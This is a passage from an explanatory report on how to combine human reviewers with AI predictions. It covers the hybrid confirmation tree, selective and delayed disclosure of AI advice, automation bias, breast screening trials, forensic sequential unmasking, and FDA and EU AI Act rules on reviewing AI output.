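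The tree's accuracy also depends on the tiebreaker's skill. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without AI, Berger and colleagues sorted participants into thirds by their unaided accuracy. With a tiebreaker from the top third, the tree was 5.6 to 17 points more accurate than advice, depending on the skill of the first person. With one from the bottom third, it was 1 to 3.3 points less accurate. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors make the initial judgments and its best diagnosticians settle the disagreements.

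Four of the datasets included a total of 16 further conditions in which people saw explanations. The tree was more accurate in 11 of them, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which unaided people did little better than chance. Tiebreakers that inaccurate overrule many of the AI's correct answers, so people did better by following the AI.

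The 11 wins are less impressive than they sound. Three were against displays that showed highlights, a heatmap or similar examples but hid the AI's recommendation. Another seven came from the beer and book reviews that Bansal and colleagues used, and the interval for each included zero. The clearest win over explained advice was among dermatologists judging skin lesions, with the tree ahead by about three points.

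The reanalysis used existing judgments, so the tiebreakers did not know they were breaking ties. In real use, a tiebreaker would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might take more care. The first person might take less care, knowing that someone else would review any disagreement with the AI. The reanalysis cannot show either effect.

### What the advice had done to people

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with both unaided and advised people, so the effect of the advice itself follows by subtraction:

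| Difference in accuracy | AI-right cases | AI-wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tree compared with people without AI | +15.9 points | −17.2 points |
| Tree compared with people who saw advice | +10.4 | −11.9 |
| People who saw advice compared with people without AI | +5.5 | −5.3 |

The bottom row gives a rough estimate of the effect of hiding an AI's recommendation and making no other use of it. Reviewers would catch about five more of every 100 AI errors but reject between five and six more of every 100 right answers. Because the AI was right on 77% of cases, its advice raised average accuracy by about three points, even though it caused over-reliance in the strict sense.

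The true loss on cases the AI got wrong could be larger. In half of the datasets, the advised people had already judged the same cases alone, which may have made them harder to sway. They were also seeing each case for the second time, which could have improved their answers whatever the AI advised.

### Why the tree let more AI errors through

The tree and the advice differ only in what happens after a person and the AI disagree. With advice, the person decides whether to change their answer. In the tree, someone else judges the case afresh. The table shows how often each method ended with the right answer:

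| After the first disagreement | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person who saw the advice | 34% | 80% |
| Tiebreaker in the tree | 71% | 47% |

(Berger and colleagues estimated these rates in a separate model, so they do not multiply out exactly to the differences in the previous table.)

People who saw advice mostly kept their own answers, which was a mistake when the AI was right but protected them when it was wrong. The tiebreakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time.

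The tiebreakers never saw the AI's output, so it cannot have induced their errors. These were shared errors, as the tiebreakers tended to fail on the same cases as the AI because those cases were hard or the available information was misleading. Otherwise, one would expect tiebreakers to do better when the AI was wrong, since the first person had got those cases right, but they did much worse.

The AI's vote does more harm when people and the AI tend to make the same errors. In the tree, two people in a row must be right to overrule a wrong AI answer, and the cases the AI gets wrong are the ones people find hardest.

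In every 100 cases, the tree produces about eight more correct decisions than advice when the AI is right and 2.7 fewer when the AI is wrong. The tree is therefore the better of the two if missing an AI error does less than about 2.9 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. If a missed error does more than about 3.5 times as much harm, one unaided person does better than either procedure. These thresholds are rough, but in many safety reviews the ratio of harms is probably above both.

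Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, extend the accuracy formula to correlated judgments. They measure correlation with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as their accuracies would produce by chance and 1 when they always agree. To obtain a given κ, the model has the AI and the tiebreaker each copy the first person's answer with probability

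α = κ·[pL(1 − pF) + (1 − pL)pF] / [2pL(1 − pL)]

where pL is the first person's accuracy and pF the accuracy of the judge who copies. The copying is only a mathematical device, since nobody in the tree sees another judge's answer. In the worked example, a κ of 0.3 for both pairs lowers the tree's accuracy from 86.25% to 81.0%, one point above the AI alone. At 0.4, the tree is slightly less accurate than the AI.

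Even this model is too optimistic about cases the AI gets wrong. It links the tiebreaker to the AI only through the first person, so at a κ of 0.3 the tiebreaker is right 82.5% of the time when the first person is right and the AI is wrong, but 52.5% of the time when the AI is right and the first person is wrong. Real tiebreakers showed the opposite pattern. A better model would allow some cases to be hard for all three judges.

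On six datasets, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. Only one of the six, the deepfake videos, was also among the ten. The AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six, so the tree never achieved complementary performance. It mainly suits organisations that need a person to approve every decision and cannot afford three.

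A designer can change which mistakes the tree makes by adjusting the threshold at which the AI calls a case positive. In cancer screening, lowering the threshold makes the AI call more images malignant, and two people are then needed to clear each of those images. This reduces missed cancers but increases false alarms.

A team checking an AI's work could also drop the tiebreaker and hold back every answer where the reviewer and the AI disagree. In the worked example with independent errors, this would stop 75% of the AI's errors, as many as an unaided reviewer would find. It would also hold back 25% of the AI's correct answers, which someone would have to examine further.

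Combining the judgments cannot correct a case when all of them are wrong. Reducing these shared errors would require an AI trained to find what people miss, as Amin and colleagues proposed and the economist Alex Moehring suggested in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

A system can also ask for the person's answer first and then decide whether to show the AI's. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with predictions of how likely a criminal defendant was to break the terms of pretrial release. They trained a model on 6,250 earlier human predictions to recognise when an algorithm's estimate was likely to be more accurate than the person's. The person saw the estimate and could revise their answer only in those cases.

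In the experiment, 1,096 online workers each judged 50 defendants. The score in the table is one minus the squared error, averaged over predictions, so higher is better. A false alarm is a defendant whom the worker rated as high risk but who kept to the terms, and a miss is one rated as low risk who broke them.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
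| Never | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| At random | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Always, after giving their own | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Whenever it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% |

Selective advice gave a better score than constant advice. The bottom row shows how much more a perfect rule could improve the score, though only an experimenter who already knows the outcomes can apply that rule. But people who received selective advice missed more of the defendants who went on to break the terms. If misses are the more harmful mistake, as they often are in a safety review, the improvement in the average score is misleading.

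People also followed advice more often when it was rare. When they saw an algorithm's estimate that differed from their own, people with selective advice adopted it exactly 73.5% of the time, compared with 30.5% for those who always saw it. Among people who saw advice at random, those who happened to see less of it followed it more. Making advice rare therefore increases both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice. The model correctly chose whether to show the estimate 74.1% of the time.

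Procedures that rely on independent judgments may not secure them just by having people answer before they see the algorithm's estimate. People in the group that always saw the estimate answered first each time, yet their initial answers came to resemble the algorithm's. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero. People who never saw its estimates predicted zero in 10.5% of cases, and they were more accurate than usual when they did. People who always saw the estimates almost stopped predicting zero, while those given selective advice predicted it in 11.0% of cases.

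When people answer before seeing the AI's output, that output can't influence their answer on that case, but what they learned from earlier cases still can. If a hospital used the confirmation tree and told its doctors the AI's answer after every case, their judgments could slowly lose the independence from the AI that the tree depends on.

### Letting the AI decide the confident cases

Agarwal and colleagues, the economists who ran the fact-checking experiment in the theory section, instead recommend letting the AI decide the statements it is confident about and showing people its exact probability on the rest. In their experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access, the best policy was to let the AI decide alone when it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%. People who saw probabilities in those ranges did worse than if they had followed the AI.

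The second stage of the experiment compared four main policies, along with the three-level signal described earlier:

| | People saw the AI's probability | People did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| People decided every statement | 72.3% | 68.9% |
| The AI decided the confident ones | 74.9% | 74.7% |

The AI alone was right on 73.3% of statements. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing its output on the uncertain ones added only 0.2 points, well within chance (p = 0.44). The experiment therefore gives no real reason to show or hide the AI's output on uncertain cases. It conflicts with the case for withholding mostly over who should decide the cases where the AI is confident.

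On those cases, the two recommendations serve different goals. Agarwal and colleagues looked for the policy with the highest average accuracy. If an AI is usually right when confident, that average rises when people don't intervene, but then nobody checks its confident mistakes. Google DeepMind's routing by confidence also left such mistakes unchecked.

The gap remains with better models. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and giving it web search. The new model on its own was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people and raise accuracy only to 86.7%. People were right on about two-thirds of statements in the uncertain range, so they would make roughly five of the 13 errors left in every 100 statements. The model would make the other eight or so, on statements that people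 never see. Many of those may not be real errors, since the researchers examined 20 of the model's apparent mistakes and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

"Full disclosure" also meant something narrower here than in the DeepMind study, where raters missed more of the AI's errors after reading its rationale and recommendation. Agarwal and colleagues showed people only a single number, with no argument. On the statements that people decided under the best policy, that number was between 33% and 69%, so it barely favoured either answer.

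The people and the AI also had fairly different information. Participants reported using outside sources for over 60% of statements, while GPT-4o had no web access. The assessments of people who worked without the AI's output correlated with the AI's at 0.20 on false statements and 0.13 on true ones. The overlap models predict that disclosure helps in these conditions. An AI that searches the same web pages as its reviewers would probably overlap with them more. The projection for GPT-5.6 Sol also assumes that people would respond to its scores as they did to GPT-4o's.

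Agarwal and colleagues left out procedures that ask for the human's judgment first, partly because people might exaggerate their answers to influence the outcome. They estimated that an ideal combination of each person's answer with the AI's probability would be right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than their recommended policy. This estimate is weak evidence about a procedure like the confirmation tree, because people gave their answers after seeing the AI's probability and the combination had no tiebreaker.

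In *Calibrated Coarsening* (2025), the economists Dreyfuss and Hoong propose an alternative to full disclosure of an AI's scores. They divide the scores into a few broad grades, with cutoffs chosen to offset people's biases. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a two-grade signal beat the full score in that work, in a setting where the AI had all the information the humans had. This again suggests that exact scores are most useful to reviewers who have information the AI lacks.

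If a system withholds its prediction only on uncertain cases, reviewers may infer that a case is uncertain when they see no prediction. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), an experiment with wildlife conservation data, people became significantly more accurate when they learned that the AI had passed a case to them but did not see its prediction. From the message, they knew that the case needed care, but they had no suggested answer.

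The results were less favourable when the AI withheld only part of its output. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians considered several possible diagnoses at once, and the AI left out the predictions it was unsure of. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more of the conditions that were present. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the AI had ruled the condition out. Only clinicians who were new to AI missed more conditions, so training or a clearer label for withheld predictions might prevent this.

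## Screening programmes, forensic guidance, surveys and law

The PRAIM study in Germany's breast screening programme tested delayed disclosure on a far larger scale than any laboratory experiment. From July 2021 to February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites read mammograms from more than 460,000 women. When they used the AI, it warned them about a suspicious mammogram only after they had called it normal. Radiologists found more cancers with the AI than without it, and did not recall more women. But they chose when to use it, and no comparison group saw its warnings from the start, so PRAIM cannot show that the delay caused the improvement.

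### A warning after the first reading

In the German programme, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, January 2025) describes how an AI system from the company Vara fits into this routine.

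The system tags the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as "normal" in the worklist, where radiologists see the tag before they open the images. It shows nothing at first for the most suspicious 1.5%. If the radiologist calls one of these normal, an alert appears with a suspicious region marked, and the radiologist can change the assessment or reject the alert. The remaining examinations, which the AI cannot classify with confidence either way, get neither a tag nor an alert.

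Radiologists who already suspect cancer never see the alert, so it cannot reinforce a false alarm. However, a radiologist who opens an untagged examination knows that the AI did not class it as normal, though not how suspicious the AI rated it or which part of the image affected the rating. Across the study, doctors found cancer in about 14 of every 1,000 untagged examinations and in fewer than 0.2 of every 1,000 that the AI classed as normal.

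After statistical adjustment, the groups compared as follows:

| | At least one radiologist used the AI | Neither used it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% |

Detection rose by 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), while the difference in recalls could be due to chance. Much of the increase in detection was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Its rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which was not statistically significant.

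Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them. Doctors later diagnosed 204 cancers among these women, 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although a second radiologist also read each examination and may have flagged some. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, so they did not simply follow the AI. It will take two or three years of follow-up to learn whether they were right to reject them.

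The "normal" tags, which radiologists saw before reading, carry the greater risk of inducing errors. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, 30 seconds on those with no confident prediction, and 99 seconds on those the AI found highly suspicious. Unremarkable images take less time to read, but the tag could also have made radiologists less careful. The study could not separate these explanations because it could not measure reading times without the AI.

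The raw counts give a rough idea of how many cancers this could cause radiologists to miss. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the AI classed as normal in the AI group, and 25 among 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36. The shortfall of 16 could be due to chance or to how radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI. Even if the shortfall is real, it is small compared with the 204 cancers diagnosed after alerts.

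### Why PRAIM cannot isolate the effect of delay

Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI software, and some decided after seeing how the software had tagged it. These radiologists used the AI software to read examinations tagged "normal". For the rest, they switched to their usual software, partly because it let them enlarge all four views at once. This left the control group with a disproportionate share of likely cancers.

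The main results depend heavily on statistical adjustment. In the raw figures, detection was about 8% higher in the AI group and recalls were 16% higher. Adjusting for the AI's prediction and for which radiologists had read the examination raised the difference in detection to 17.6% and turned the increase in recalls into a small reduction. Eisemann and colleagues tried several other methods and got similar results. They also ran a placebo analysis, which should have found no effect. It found one of 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias is still possible. Vara funded the study, took part in its design and employs three of the researchers.

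The switching also contaminated the comparison, because radiologists counted as working without AI even if they had seen that an examination lacked a "normal" tag before reading it in the ordinary software.

Random assignment would have solved these problems, but the study would still have compared the whole package with no AI. To measure the effect of delay, researchers would need a third group that saw the marked regions from the start. In the dermatology experiment described earlier, people who answered before seeing the AI's output did better on cases the AI got wrong. That is more direct evidence for delay, although the experiment was far smaller and did not take place in a clinic.

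### Screening with the scores in view

In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI software assessed examinations before radiologists read them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists decision support. The radiologists could see the risk scores as they read, so they did not have to form their own view first.

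MASAI, which assigned women at random, had results at least as good as PRAIM's. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, and that AI support reduced reading work by 44%. Sánchez describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. MASAI's larger gain in detection does not show that early disclosure is better than delay, because the two studies used different software in different countries and MASAI also changed how many people read each examination.

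MASAI also offers a better test of whether people and AI miss the same cases. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, include cancers that both the radiologist and the AI missed. There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support. The reduction was not statistically significant, but a large rise in joint misses would probably have increased the number.

A smaller study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, points the other way. Radiologists read a set of examinations containing unusually many cancers. With AI decision support, they cleared more women, including some who had cancer. Their sensitivity (the share of cancers they flagged) fell by 7%, while their specificity (the share of healthy women they cleared) rose by 28%. The mean time for two readings fell from 21 to 13 seconds.

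A second Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from the radiologists entirely. The AI acted as a third reader, and any examination above a set risk score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement, which resembles the hybrid confirmation tree, also did better than two radiologists alone. Screening programmes have reported gains whether the AI's output was shown, delayed or hidden, but none has compared these options directly.

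### Hiding and delaying in forensic work

Forensic scientists worried about this problem before modern AI, because fingerprint examiners have long worked from computer-ranked lists of candidates. Stewart and Kukucka quote Gibb and Riemen's advice "to remove the score and shuffle the candidate list for comparison", which would hide the ranking. The casework experiment with misplaced matches supports shuffling the list more directly than removing the score.

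In *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, Gibb and Riemen (2023) propose the Dutch police's fingerprint workflow as a benchmark for other forces. Riemen manages the Dutch police's national criminal biometrics system. He and Gibb note that most fingerprint systems were built only to search and offer little support for procedures that reduce bias. The Dutch system includes a double-blind protocol for analysing, comparing, evaluating and verifying prints, according to *Digital capture of fingerprints in a disaster victim identification setting*, an account of how Dutch police helped to identify the victims of flight MH17.

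The other proposal is to delay showing examiners the suspect's print. Under linear sequential unmasking, they first analyse the print from the crime scene and record its features. The psychologist Itiel Dror, who also ran the casework experiment, explains in *Biased and Biasing* that an examiner who sees the suspect's print first may look for its features in the blurred print from the scene, and then count them as evidence of a match. An official inquiry found this kind of circular reasoning after the FBI wrongly linked the American lawyer Brandon Mayfield to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The FBI's laboratory then put more emphasis on working from the crime-scene print to the suspect's.

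An extended version, LSU-E, applies the idea to any expert judgment. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives LSU-E's three criteria for ordering information: how biasing, how objective and how relevant to the task it is. Experts start with the evidence itself and move towards whatever is most likely to sway them. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's writing. By these criteria, an AI's verdict should come late because, although relevant, it is someone else's conclusion.

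Examiners can still change their minds after the later information arrives. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure restricts which changes they can make and that they should document them. A laboratory that later learns the right answers could use these records to count how often each examiner accepted good and bad corrections from the computer. Those counts give the hit rate and false alarm rate from signal detection theory. Most organisations that use AI have no way to measure these rates for their own staff.

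Police facial recognition searches generally lack these safeguards. Stewart and Kukucka report that many systems show a confidence score and biographical details, such as previous convictions, beside each candidate's face. In their experiment, random scores changed how similar people thought the faces were. Many agencies do not require training in facial recognition, and few users have had any. Professional examiners have made errors on about 30% of simulated searches, even with clearer images than police usually have. It is not known how many forces hide the scores or record the reviewer's judgment before revealing them.

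### What reviewers ask for

Reviewers mostly want to see the AI's output, but not always at the start. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who used AI on chest X-rays every day, and 10 AI experts. The radiologists considered heatmaps and confidence levels the most essential things to display. Some also wanted written reasons, and one asked how accurate the model was and which findings it handled well or badly.

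Many of the same radiologists wanted to control when this output appeared, so that they could form an impression before overlaying the heatmap on the original image. Several described reading the film, making a preliminary diagnosis, consulting the AI, and returning to the film wherever the AI's output differed from their diagnosis. This is close to linear sequential unmasking, but the radiologists do not record their first judgment, so a busy one can skip that step undetected.

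The interviews recorded preferences and did not measure effects on accuracy. One radiologist said that an explanation makes the AI look more trustworthy, but a rationale does harm when it makes a wrong answer look trustworthy too. Another said the heatmap boosted their confidence, yet heatmaps alone did not improve accuracy in the earlier experiment with radiographers. Most participants thought that doctors trusted AI too little more often than too much. They also warned about workload, and one AI expert objected to even a single extra click on a task that doctors repeat a hundred times. If doctors must record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, doing so would need to take very little effort.

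Participants in Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026) acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to make decisions about real $10,000 loans. Roughly 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when offered one, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the AI's prediction and more likely to avoid its explanation, which might reveal that the AI had penalised borrowers for their race or sex. The avoidance faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the demographic details. These participants seem to have avoided the explanations because of what they might learn rather than the effort of reading them. When explanations revealed such a penalty, people became more likely to override the AI's profit-maximising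 recommendation.

A second experiment removed the moral conflict. An AI had labelled a loan high-risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because participants could discount the label if the gap had caused it. Yet the amount they offered fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan explained this reasoning to them.

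In this case, the reviewer knew something the AI did not, and learned from the explanation where that knowledge applied. This is a good argument for showing some explanations without waiting for reviewers to ask. It also limits what we can learn from surveys, since people may request explanations that only reassure them and skip ones that would help them correct the AI.

### US law: reviewing the basis of a recommendation

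American law gives makers of some clinical software a reason to show the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but since December 2016 the statute has excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a device. To be excluded, according to the text published by GovInfo, the software must let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professionals are not meant to rely primarily on them.

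The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images. Most of the medical AI in the experiments described so far, including systems for mammograms, X-rays and skin lesions, therefore remains under FDA regulation even if it explains its recommendations. Companies may still withhold the basis of their software's recommendations, but the product is then regulated as a device.

The FDA issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on January 6 and reissued it on January 29. The guidance is not legally binding. It recommends a plain-language account of how the software works, the data behind it and its validation results, along with relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data. It also advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the details that matter most to the decision first. Much of this is general information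 that doctors could read in advance, or evidence about the patient, and none of it requires a paragraph arguing for one diagnosis.

The FDA treats automation bias as a reason for these conditions. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the bias grows when doctors must act urgently, because they lack time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the independent-review test, however good its explanations are. This is consistent with the laboratory finding that explanations help mainly when people can check them easily.

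Another part of the FDA guidance may work against independent judgment. Software that offers a ranked list of options can qualify for the exclusion, but software that gives a single specific diagnosis does not. This gives developers a reason to offer lists, although the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In the experiment with 101 radiologists, a ranked list of five diagnoses led more people to follow wrong answers than a single diagnosis did. That software read scans, so it would not qualify for the exclusion, but a list drawn from symptoms and laboratory results could have the same effect.

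Delayed disclosure appears compatible with the exclusion. The statute requires that a professional be able to review the basis of a recommendation, but it doesn't require the basis to appear before the professional has formed an opinion. Software could have the professional enter a provisional diagnosis, then show its recommendation and the basis together. Software that showed the recommendation but permanently hid its basis would not qualify. Software that shows only evidence could also qualify, since the FDA's examples include software that matches a patient's details to published research without naming a diagnosis.

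### EU law: interpreting the output and knowing the bias

Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's page, providers of high-risk systems must enable the people who oversee them to interpret the output correctly, to override or disregard it, and to remain aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias). These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the text mentions interpretation tools only as an example of something to consider. It does not require a confidence score or a written rationale for every case.

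These duties are not yet in force because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include certain uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product-safety law.

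The AI Act's duty to make people aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself, since doctors trained in AI literacy have still followed wrong AI advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty will be hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A system that records the reviewer's judgment before showing its own does more to address the cause than an on-screen warning.

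Such a delay should satisfy Article 14, because the overseer eventually sees the output, can use any available tools to interpret it, and can override it. Hiding the output permanently is harder to reconcile with the article's text. In the confirmation tree, neither person sees the AI's answer, so neither can knowingly override it. An organisation using the tree would probably need someone else who can inspect the AI's answers and stop or reverse their use. These readings are tentative because no court or regulator appears to have ruled on either design.

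Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. "Separately" suggests that they should not influence each other, but both are checking a match the system proposed, and the rule does not bar them from seeing its score. A misleading score may therefore lead both to the same error. EU or national law can waive the rule for police and border control where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

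### Reasons for people other than the reviewer

A rationale that does not improve a reviewer's accuracy may still matter to the person the decision affects. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of how people view automated decisions, participants wanted explanations so that they could find mistakes such as wrong data behind a poor credit score, expose discrimination in hiring, and learn what to do differently next time. One American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Some also saw an explanation as a sign of respect.

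Experiments that count correct answers cannot settle this argument. The loan officers in Chan's study overrode the AI when they learned that it penalised women or non-White borrowers, even though following its recommendation would have made more money. A study that scored only repayment would have counted those overrides as errors.

Accountability also requires an explanation of what actually influenced the AI. The checkable justification that Fok and Weld recommend for reviewers is therefore not enough for someone who suspects discrimination. For example, a financial justification for refusing a loan could have every figure correct and still hide that the applicant's race drove the score. Organisations may therefore need to keep two records, one to help the reviewer check the case and one that faithfully describes what influenced the AI.

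The reviewer need not see either record before forming a judgment. A lender could store the AI's reasons and ask the loan officer for a provisional decision, with reasons, before showing the officer the AI's reasons. An applicant or auditor could later see what each had concluded and whether the officer had changed the decision. That is a better basis for an appeal than a single final decision in which nobody can separate the officer's reasoning from the AI's.

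This takes time that emergency staff may not have, and it works only if the officer sees the AI's reasons before the decision becomes final. If the lender withheld them until an appeal, the officer could not use them to stop a discriminatory refusal, and the applicant would have to discover and challenge it afterwards.
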